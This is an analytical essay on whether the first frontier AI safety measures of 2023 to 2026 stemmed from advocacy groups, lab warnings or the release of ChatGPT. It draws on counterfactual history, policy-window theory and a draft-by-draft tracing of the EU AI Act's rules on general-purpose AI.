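# Did AI Safety Policy Come from Advocates or from Events Such as the Release of ChatGPT?

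## What it means to say a policy would have happened anyway

AI safety policy deals with severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a system escaping its users' control. Between 2023 and 2026, governments adopted their first measures aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The European Union wrote rules for what it calls general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws.

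These measures followed both OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and years of work by charities, think tanks and funders who wanted governments to act on AI risk. Judging how much that work mattered means comparing actual policy with a counterfactual baseline, the policy that governments would have made if organised advocates had been absent and all else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe this baseline. Nearly all causal statements imply such a comparison, as Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, although some historians dismiss these comparisons as parlour games. For example, anyone who says that ChatGPT produced the British safety institute is also saying that without ChatGPT Britain would probably have had no institute, or a different or later one.

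### Three explanations and an opposing force

A shock is a sudden public event that moves an issue up the political agenda, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. On this account, many people encountered a fluent chatbot, the press and voters took notice, and ministers needed a policy to announce. A competent civil service would then have proposed a testing body or a reporting rule without advocates, who supplied at most some of the wording.

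Lab statements, meaning public or private warnings about AI risk from the leaders of the companies that build the models, offer a different explanation. When the head of an AI company tells a minister that its products may become dangerous, the minister has a reason to act that no charity can give, because the speaker seems to be arguing against a commercial interest.

The remaining explanation mainly credits advocates, meaning organisations and funders that work for AI safety policy from outside government and the AI companies, along with the staff they place or pay for. Its supporters can point out that ChatGPT was an ambiguous event. A popular and mostly harmless chatbot might just as well have persuaded governments that AI was safe and useful and that they should speed it up. A shock opens a policy window, a short period in which attention, available proposals and political will coincide,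 but people still have to have the proposals ready and describe the event as a danger.

In practice the three overlap. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement on AI risk whose signatories include two co-founders of OpenAI and the then head of Inflection AI, so a lab statement can be partly the work of advocates.

Any baseline should also include organised opposition. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that the failure of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, in 2024 left behind a coalition of smaller companies and academics friendly to open-source software, which had largely kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made substantive concessions. Leicht expects the same people to organise faster against the next bill, because they now know one another and know which attacks work. Some of this resistance would exist without advocates,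 since many companies and politicians dislike new rules of any kind, but some is a reaction to the advocates themselves. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, treat this as a general hazard of advocacy, since an early success can provoke opponents and make later change harder.

Without advocates, part of the opposition would not exist either, so the advocates' net effect may be smaller than their visible victories, or even negative. Leicht comes close to that conclusion. He doubts that two years of campaigning raised the chance of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much, because medium-sized accidents would have raised awareness anyway, while the opposition now has money and practice. But he wrote in December 2024, before the three states had passed their frontier laws, and he grants that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous abruptly, without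 such accidents first.

### Existence, timing, content and durability

The question "did advocates cause it?" runs together four outcomes that can have different causes.

Existence is whether a measure came about at all. SB 1047 never became law, so its supporters did not achieve this in 2024. Timing is when a measure came about. Britain founded its safety institute in 2023, but it might otherwise have founded one after some later scare. Content is what the measure said. Two executive orders on AI could differ in content if both paid for research and warned against discrimination but only one set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a company has a legal duty, such as reporting to the government. Durability is whether the measure lasted. Leicht warned that Biden's order was at risk because safety advocates had failed to protect it from party politics, and President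 Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A measure could easily owe its timing to a shock, one of its clauses to advocates, and its early end to opponents, so we have to specify the outcome before arguing about its causes. Levy demands the same of historians who claim that there would have been no war if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. They might mean a local war between Austria and Serbia or a world war, and they might mean no war that summer or none for the next several years.

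Whether a policy would have happened anyway also depends on how specifically it is described. If the policy is a British institute with a certain name, budget and chair in a certain month, almost every contributor looks indispensable, since a small change anywhere would have altered some part of it. Almost no one looks indispensable if the policy is "some government action on AI, sooner or later", because hardly anything could have prevented that. Levy recommends a moderately specific description. For the British case, that might be a public body with the staff and access to test frontier models, in place by the end of 2024.

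### How far back to remove the advocates

Anyone who imagines a world without advocates has to pick a date on which they disappear. The usual advice, which Levy calls the minimal-rewrite rule, is to change as little of history as possible. A missed shot in Sarajevo meets this standard, but a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does not, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the absence of a Cold War to democracy alone. Philosophers similarly hold the past fixed until just before the supposed change, which is the standard reading of "if this had not happened" according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

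For AI policy, the rule favours imagining a world without advocates from the start of 2023 onward. In that world, ChatGPT is already public, the AI companies exist, and their leaders and the leading researchers hold the same opinions they did in reality. It excludes only the advocates' later lobbying, help with drafting and placement of staff.

People from the same circles as the advocates had influenced the AI companies long before ChatGPT's release. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take AI far beyond human intelligence seriously, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start that company. Without those circles, OpenAI might not exist, and something like ChatGPT might have come later or from a company whose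 leaders didn't regularly warn about their own products. Removing the advocates' circles from history that early would therefore also remove part of the shock of ChatGPT and many of the companies' warnings.

It is hard to say how much depended on one man. DeepMind's founders might have found another investor, and a founder's praise for someone is weak evidence of what would have happened without him. But the anecdotes do show that the earlier a hypothetical removes the advocates, the harder it is to keep everything else the same without contradiction. Levy's example is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who calculated how the American economy would have grown without railways and assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have replaced them. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. A baseline that removes two decades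 of worry about AI but keeps every company founder influenced by it has the same flaw.

The earlier the imagined change, the less confident we can also be about what would have followed. Removing the advocates in 2023 means forecasting a few years from a known starting point, while removing them in 2005 means forecasting nearly two decades in which any step could have gone differently. A foundation deciding whether to pay for lobbying needs the 2023 version. A historian studying where official concern about AI came from needs the 2005 version and has to accept much less certainty.

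With either date, later events might still have led to the same outcome. An attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of escalation in the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, who had served as national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if one were missed, another would come along. ChatGPT may have been similarly replaceable, since another company could have released a similar product within a year or so. Advocacy groups may be replaceable too, if other people would have founded similar ones. In either case, removing the original would have affected when a policy appeared more than whether it did.

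### Why the shares can add up to more than the whole

Even if everyone accepts the same baseline, it does not give a single figure for the advocates' share of the credit. For example, suppose the chance of a legislature passing a frontier AI law is as follows:

| | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| **No advocates** | 5% | 40% |
| **Advocates** | 10% | 80% |

Given the shock, advocates raise the law's chance of passing from 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 points. Given the advocates, the shock raises it from 10% to 80%, a gain of 70 points. These gains sum to 110 points, but the total increase from 5% to 80% is only 75. Advocates alone add 5 points and the shock alone adds 35, which leaves 35 points that appear only when both are present. The 40-point and 70-point gains both include those 35 points, so adding the gains counts them twice. There is therefore no single answer to what share of the law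 was due to advocates, but given the shock, its chance would have been 40 points lower without them.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when a disease has several causes. They calculate an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would disappear if one exposure were removed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* explains that the fractions for all exposures may sum to more than 100%. The same is true of the invented law. In 100 runs of history with both the shock and the advocates, the law would pass in 80. Assuming that neither ever blocks a law that would otherwise have passed, the law would have failed in 40 of those 80 runs (50%) without the advocates and in 70 of them (87.5%) without the shock.

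The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit so that the shares sum to the total. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. If the advocates come first, they add 5 points and the shock then adds 70. If the shock comes first, it adds 35 and the advocates then add 40. The advocates' average is 22.5 points and the shock's is 52.5, which together make 75. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the method for dividing credit among charities because the shares always sum to the total, equivalent contributors get equal credit, and the result does not depend on who arrived first.

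The Shapley value settles how to divide a fixed sum of credit under its rules, but not who counts as a separate party. Suppose the shock was two things, a product release and a run of lab statements, and neither moves legislators without the other. The law's chances in each scenario are unchanged, but the advocates' Shapley value drops from 22.5 to about 16.7 points because they now share the joint gain with two partners instead of one. Sempere works through a similar case with made-up figures, in which a small charity raises a state's vaccination rate by sending reminders to parents. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one actor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, each of them necessary.

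The Shapley value is also not a general guide to what to do next. Once ChatGPT was out, a funder who believed these figures should have expected advocacy to add 40 points, because the shock had already happened. A funder deciding in 2021 did not know whether a shock would come. If the chance was 20%, the expected gain was 20% of 40 plus 80% of 5, or 12 points. The Shapley figure of 22.5 is right for that funder only if the chance of a shock was 50%.

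The figures can also err in the other direction. A result is overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it, as when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. Each man's counterfactual contribution is zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If a public already alarmed by ChatGPT and a well-prepared set of advocates would each have been enough for a law, then the law would have happened without the advocates and would also have happened without ChatGPT, but neither fact proves that the other cause was responsible.

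The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a backup assassin who lowers his gun when he sees his partner fire. The partner caused the death, but the victim would have died without him. Policy often has similar backups. If advocates hand over a draft in March, the officials who would otherwise have written one in May never start, and the files will contain only the advocates' draft.

Advocates can bring forward a policy that would have passed later anyway. Imagine a state that passes a transparency law for AI companies in 2025 because of advocates and would have passed the same law in 2027 without them. The advocates obtained two extra years of the law, and the value of those years depends on what AI companies built and released during them. Someone who checked only whether the law would exist without the advocates would attribute all of it to them at the end of 2026 and none of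 it at the end of 2027. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a medical distinction, made by Sander Greenland and James Robins, that fits this example. Excess cases would not have occurred without the exposure. Etiologic cases are those in which the exposure played a causal part, including people who would have fallen ill later anyway. A law brought forward by two years is etiologic from the start and stops being excess in 2027.

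### Testing the explanations in a single case

Nobody can rerun 2023 a hundred times, so the percentages in such examples are invented. Scholars can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking for the dated evidence that each rival explanation predicts. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these checks by what passing or failing each one would prove.

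A claim that fails a hoop test is rejected. For example, if advocates put a compute threshold into a law, they must have proposed one before it appeared in the draft. If they first proposed it later, the claim is false. An earlier proposal does not prove the claim, since officials may have had the idea independently. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as a clause that repeats an advocate's memo down to an unusual number or a misprint. Finding such evidence strongly supports the claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly because most influence leaves no such trace.

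Later scholars have restated these tests in terms of probability, and Collier endorsed the change in a 2019 addendum. Suppose an investigator starts undecided, at 50%, and assigns the following invented probabilities to the evidence.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
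| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

The hoop test is useful mainly when a claim fails it, and the smoking-gun test mainly when a claim passes it. Collier also describes weak clues, which he calls straws in the wind, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others. Doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who assess programmes and policies.

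Collier takes his examples from a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective clears two suspects and is left with a third. This kind of elimination works badly for AI policy because advocates and events may both have contributed. The 2019 addendum acknowledges that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Proof that advocates wrote a clause does not rule out a shock, such as the release of ChatGPT, as the reason there was a bill to put it in. Because of the problem of backups, such proof also does not show that the clause depended on advocates. To show that, an investigator also needs evidence of what officials would have written without them.

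Dates are the most reliable evidence of whether the AI measures would have happened anyway. A proposal that officials had drafted before November 2022 cannot have originated with ChatGPT's release, though it may have passed because of it. Successive drafts are the next most reliable, because a version written before advocates intervened is the closest thing to a written record of what the policy would have been without them. Options that officials considered and narrowly rejected are also good evidence. Levy regards them as the soundest material for historical "what ifs", but cautions that people do not write down every option.

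Testimony is plentiful but needs more care. The article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review observes that many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing any law, and officials have reason to present a decision as their own. An admission against the speaker's interest, such as a civil servant's account of copying an outside proposal, is better evidence than either. Hindsight also distorts testimony. Levy cites research finding that people who know an outcome rate it as having been more likely all along, and that events that once seemed improbable, like the end of the Cold War, later look overdetermined. Someone who says in 2026 that governments were bound to set up safety institutes may be showing little more than this bias. Forecasts and memos written before the event can partly correct for it.

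The last check is to compare places that experienced the same shock. ChatGPT was news in London, Brussels, Washington and Sacramento within the same few weeks. If the shock alone was enough, governments in similar positions should have adopted similar measures at similar times. Where they did not, something local made the difference. That local factor may not have been advocacy, because governments also differ in their legislative calendars, the importance of their AI companies and the interests of the politicians in office. Advocates also tend to spend money where they expect politicians to listen, so strong advocacy and a willing government often occur together. Levy recommends combining comparison with process tracing wherever a close match exists, but calls that condition "a big 'if'".

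## What earlier shocks and lobbying campaigns did to policy

Political scientists have studied enough sudden events and organised campaigns from before AI to estimate roughly how often policy changes in response. They have also studied a few of the events closely enough to separate their direct effects on policy from the effects of campaigners' use of them.

### Policy windows and focusing events

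The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for a 1984 book. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises Kingdon's model as three streams. The problem stream contains conditions competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals already worked out, and the politics stream covers party control, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood. A window opens when someone joins all three.

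Kingdon thought that statistics about problems are often too dull to open a policy window, so an event has to draw attention to them. He called this a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined a potential focusing event more strictly: it is sudden and fairly rare, it harms or threatens an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get.

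The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska fits the theory well. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The spill determined when Congress acted, but people had been arguing since the 1970s over what a law should contain.

Many disasters lead to much less policy change. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open windows for new policy, which open more often as experience of a problem accumulates. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Congress settled on harsher penalties and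 money for school security, partly because the Constitution gave it little power over entertainment or local schools.

Birkland now thinks that events often widen a policy debate, because everyone with a favourite proposal presents it as the answer. He once expected events to narrow the debate by clarifying the problem. The political right had wanted many, if not most, of the USA Patriot Act's provisions for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A shock can therefore speed up a law while contributing little to its text.

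### How often lobbying changes policy

Famous disasters and the laws that followed them make policy change look easier than it is, because failed campaigns are soon forgotten. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, picked organisations at random from American federal lobbying records and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers' services in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

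Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. The change was large on 27 of the 40 issues where policy had changed after four years.

Money poorly predicted which side won. Where the researchers could compare the two sides, the one that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the one that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. On twelve issues, the side seeking change had far more resources than its opponents, and policy changed on five of them, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. Attention from the media and government was also only weakly related to change, but only seven issues were very prominent, so attention at the level ChatGPT received could still have a large effect.

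The position of the president's administration mattered much more:

| | Issues | Significant change within two years | Significant change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All issues** | 98 | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |
| **Administration pushed for change** | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |
| **Administration defended existing policy** | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) |

Presidents may take sides mostly when they expect to win, so the table probably overstates their power. It is still a reason to ask, about any AI measure, first whether the head of government wanted it and then who persuaded them.

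These figures can't show what policy would have been without advocates, because every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist working on it. The study only compares richer campaigns with poorer ones. Wealthy opponents also tend to get involved when a campaign looks likely to succeed. If two strong sides cancel each other out, spending will not predict the winner, even though either side would have won easily if unopposed.

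The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) makes a similar point, drawing on work by the political scientist Martin Gilens. It argues that the positions of a few entrenched groups affect which policies pass, but total spending by the two sides does not. Baumgartner and colleagues found no such effect among the 25 lobbies that *Fortune* ranked as most powerful, but those lobbies were on opposite sides of seventeen issues.

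In either case, AI safety advocates started at a disadvantage in 2023. They wanted new rules, and the side seeking change usually loses. They also had few of the entrenched positions that Gilens found to matter.

### Why one victory proves little

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that used much the same methods. For more than a decade, supporters of health care reform and supporters of a cap on carbon emissions paid for research, built coalitions that included businesses, and organised voters. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck.

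If they are right, a funder who studied only the health campaign would learn the wrong lesson, because the same tactics had failed elsewhere. The two authors recommend judging organisations over many years and many bets. By the same reasoning, if one AI law passes after a campaign, that is weak evidence that the campaign worked, and SB 1047's failure in California is weak evidence that its supporters campaigned badly.

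### The Snowden disclosures and European privacy law

A shock that comes while legislators are already working on a bill is more informative, because the bill's earlier progress shows where it was heading. Legislators were working on the EU's AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in June 2013.

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The draft required companies to get explicit consent before collecting personal data and allowed fines of up to 2% of their global income. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi 2018) describes an intense corporate campaign against it. For example, a former member of the European Parliament with fifteen years' service led Facebook's lobbying team in Brussels. By May 2013 the Parliament's lead committee had more than 3,000 amendments to consider and had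 postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, complained on 29 May that the Parliament was only watering down existing law. On 6 June the responsible commissioner, Viviane Reding, promised that protection would not fall below what Europeans already had under a 1995 directive.

The next day the Guardian and the Washington Post published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies. By Rossi's count, press coverage of internet privacy in the five largest EU countries tripled. In late 2013 the committee approved a stronger text by 48 votes to 1, and in March 2014 the full Parliament backed it with 621 votes in favour. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016.

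The GDPR mainly regulates what companies do with data, so its connection to PRISM, a government surveillance program, was not obvious. Supporters of the bill linked the two. Reding called PRISM a "wake-up call" and the reform "Europe's answer". The head of DigitalEurope, a trade association, protested that she was confusing two separate matters.

*The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) explains why the argument worked anyway. Once the public was paying attention, EU institutions worried about their legitimacy, and foreign companies lost influence while civil society gained it. An earlier paper, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, applied the same theory to five key parts of the law, using leaked position papers from business groups, and found strong support for the theory.

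The evidence is clearest on content. Albrecht and Reding described the bill's weak position days before the leak became public, so hindsight cannot have distorted their accounts, but both had a tactical reason to sound alarmed. Rossi also had a stake in the subject, as a policy director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

Kalyanpur and Newman suggest in *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone* that without Snowden's leak the GDPR might never have passed. This claim is shakier, because the Commission had already published a bill and set a minimum for it, which makes a weaker or later GDPR more likely than none. But several governments, including Germany's, were resisting the bill before the leak, so it could have stalled for years.

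The leak also involved advocacy. Snowden wanted to start a debate about privacy, and he and his collaborators timed the releases to keep it going. The case supports both explanations. Attention to the leak weakened the companies, but there was a bill to rescue only because officials had already drafted one. Its supporters also had to persuade people that a spying scandal was a reason to pass it.

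### Nuclear accidents in different countries

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 are a better example of how separate governments react to the same event than the GDPR, which EU members negotiated together. Germany shut eight reactors that year and set a timetable for closing the rest, the last of which stopped in April 2023. France and Britain kept their reactors running, and Britain went ahead with plans for new ones.

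A German government that included the Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, Merkel could return to something close to the old timetable. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power and had no comparable law to go back to.

Fukushima alone does not explain Germany's exit from nuclear power, since the same news did not lead to an exit elsewhere. If Germany's anti-nuclear groups had disappeared in March 2011, little might have changed, because their main demand had been law before and voters already shared their fears. But policy could have turned out very differently if the groups had been absent from the 1970s onward.

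The American nuclear industry's protected position in Washington had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that Birkland cites. Many people believe the accident destroyed the industry, but anyone who starts the history in 1979 will mistake an existing decline for the accident's effect. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so the industry could even present it as proof that its safety systems worked.

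### The argument over warning shots

Some people who worry about AI expect governments to act after a warning shot, an accident that reveals a danger before it does its worst harm. Sceptics cite COVID-19 as evidence against this. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet in 2022 sceptics complained that Congress still had not passed a pandemic preparedness bill and that American agencies were still funding research the sceptics considered reckless. They doubt that sensible advisers would have more influence after an AI accident than they had after the pandemic.

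COVID-19 may have been an unusual kind of shock. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it does not fit Birkland's definition because it spread over months, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. Harm from AI could also build up slowly and in many places, so it might not fit the definition either.

Another answer is that the sceptics judged lobbying too soon. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues and found lobbying both before and after their initial two-year period on 62 of them. The number of issues with some policy change rose from 30 in the second year to 40 in the fourth.

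The sceptics argue convincingly against the view that frightened governments will work out the right response. Their example is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a shock helps a prepared proposal pass, and the oil spill and the GDPR are good evidence for that claim.

### What to expect from ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT falls short of Birkland's definition of a focusing event in important ways. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it had no disaster zone or obvious victims, and millions of people liked it. It more closely resembles another of Kingdon's examples, the CAT scanner, which came to symbolise the rising cost of American medicine. Birkland would not count such symbols as focusing events, and Kingdon thought they reinforce a concern that people already vaguely feel and seldom start one.

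Success rates for laws after disasters are therefore a doubtful guide to how ChatGPT's release affected policy. Without casualties, officials had less reason to act and more freedom to decide what the event meant. But more capable models kept appearing after ChatGPT, whereas an oil spill ends. DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators of a problem sometimes accumulate so quickly that they have the same effect as a sudden event, and a series of model releases might do the same.

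If the shock explanation is right, governments should have acted soon after ChatGPT's release, using whatever proposals were available. We should also expect some of the resulting policies to be fragile. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes Project Impact, an American programme that began in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. A new administration ended it easily in 2001 because an agency had created it without a mandate from Congress.

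If statements from AI companies had decided policy, we would expect the measures to have stayed close to what the companies would accept, and to have weakened when the companies changed their minds. Industry support can also make a rule last. When American regulators cut the sulphur content of petrol around 2000, carmakers and environmentalists supported the rule and oil refiners opposed it. No one in Congress seriously tried to repeal it, and the next administration extended it to diesel.

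If advocates were decisive, both the dated drafts and the comparison between governments should show their influence. This is hard to check because advocates often work inside government. About 40% of the advocates Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials. An official who argued for testing AI models in 2023 may have reached that view alone, or may have got the idea, or even the job, through an outside group.

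## What was already under way before ChatGPT, 2019 to November 2022

To judge whether ChatGPT or the advocates brought about the measures of 2023, we need to know where policy was heading in November 2022. The European Union had gone furthest, with an AI bill that already contained rules for general-purpose AI. Its governments numbered and dated each draft, so we can trace almost month by month how those rules were added.

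### The European bill, draft by draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020. Four months after the white paper, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, but the Commission kept this approach.

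This left it unclear who would have to do the testing and paperwork if one company built a language model and another sold it as a recruitment tool. The seller would not know what data the model had learned from, and the builder would never have intended it for recruitment.

Advocates raised the problem in a public consultation that August. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August. The institute used GPT-3 as an example, complaining that the model often linked Muslims with violence. Six days later, a group of academics made a submission, most of them from two Cambridge centres, one of which studies threats to human survival. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) urged the Commission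 to work out straight away how to regulate general-purpose systems that companies put to risky uses, before such systems took over more of the market. They did not mention extinction, but argued from loopholes and harms to society, such as digital assistants that give bad medical advice or promote an ideology.

Once the Commission has proposed a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own version. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromise texts. Slovenia chaired it in late 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added general-purpose AI to the bill to exempt it. Under a new Article 52a, marketing or using general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only, make those systems subject to" the law. Anyone who put such a system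 to a high-risk use would count as its provider and take on all the duties, as the seller would in the recruitment example.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, it deleted Article 52a and added three articles covering any system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, generating video, answering questions or translating. If such a system "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, its developer would have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Developers would check their own compliance. The duties would not apply to small and medium-sized companies, or to a developer that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

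The Czech presidency softened the French text in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September. The Commission would first have to study how the requirements should apply to general-purpose AI and then adopt an implementing act, a detailed rule made under powers given by the law. The final version, in the Council's *General approach* (2022), gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt acts that "shall specify and adapt the application of the requirements" to these systems. It also covered record-keeping and human oversight, which the French text had left out, but developers would not have to meet any of the requirements until the Commission acted.

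### Did ChatGPT prompt these rules?

Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers recognised the gap after ChatGPT's release and only then decided to add provisions on general-purpose systems and foundation models, which are large models that other companies can adapt. Other scholars have described the Council's rules as a quick response to ChatGPT.

The French presidency of the Council proposed direct duties more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The claim that ChatGPT led to the Council's rules therefore fails a hoop test, because it requires the rules to have come after the release.

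The date of the formal vote probably explains the error. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. But the member states' ambassadors had unanimously agreed on 18 November to send them the text "without any changes". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treats the matter as settled on that day. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the general-purpose provisions had not changed since late September. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) responded to the finished text, saying it was "gravely troubled" by the bill's direction.

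Boine and Rolnick are right about foundation models, because Parliament wrote its rules for them in 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) makes the more defensible claim that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023, and that Parliament's text of that June was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. But even Parliament had been heavily debating the subject since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels.

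The EU would probably have had some rule on general-purpose AI without ChatGPT, although Parliament and Council could still have dropped it in negotiations. The rule would not have been specific to frontier AI, because the Council's definition covered translation software as well as the largest language models, and the duties depended on ordinary high-risk uses such as hiring. The text had no compute threshold and required no tests for dangerous capabilities. Its closest equivalent to a safety institute was a requirement that the Commission designate "one or more Union testing facilities" to give the authorities technical advice.

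### What persuaded the presidencies

The fullest account that starts before ChatGPT is *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), which argues that the Future of Life Institute and others spotted the gap in the AI Act in 2021 and that ChatGPT merely made it impossible to ignore. Risto Uuk is an interested party, since he heads the institute's European policy work and his author's note credits him with helping to shape the provisions. His dates agree with the Council's documents. However, he is generous in describing the Slovenian text as floating the idea that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, because that treatment was an exemption. *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, by academics at the Brussels Privacy Hub, described it as one at the time.

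If the Future of Life Institute persuaded anyone, it was probably the French. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, put general-purpose systems first among ten topics. Another of its papers, released on 1 May and quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), argued that responsibility for safety should be "shared with the creators of general purpose AI systems". Twelve days later the French presidency justified its new articles by the need for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The institute also had a link to the French government. Its *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (2022) describes the institute as a champion of a United Nations plan for digital cooperation, alongside the governments of France and Finland.

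This shows that the institute had the opportunity and made the argument early enough, but not that French officials needed to hear it. Twelve days is very little time to draft articles for an EU law, so the May paper is less likely to have mattered than the March one. Others were also making the case. Future of Life Institute (2022) cites ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, which had warned that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation. European governments also had an obvious interest in making American developers share the burden, because Europe had many companies that would buy models and few that could build the largest ones.

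The wording also suggests that the text came from officials. The French list of functions repeats, almost word for word, the explanation Slovenia had attached to its exemption, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. Both include image and speech recognition and "pattern detection, question answering, translation". The French evidently reused Slovenia's definition and reversed its effect. The presidencies' cover notes credit comments from national delegations, eighteen of which submitted comments before the Slovenian draft, and do not name any campaign group. Those comments, together with records of whom the delegations had met, would be better evidence than anything the institute or its critics have published.

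The release of new models may also have helped persuade policymakers. OpenAI showed its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, a month before the French draft. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* describes the question as "hotly debated" and names GPT-3, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion as the systems people had in mind. These releases were a series of shocks, each smaller than ChatGPT.

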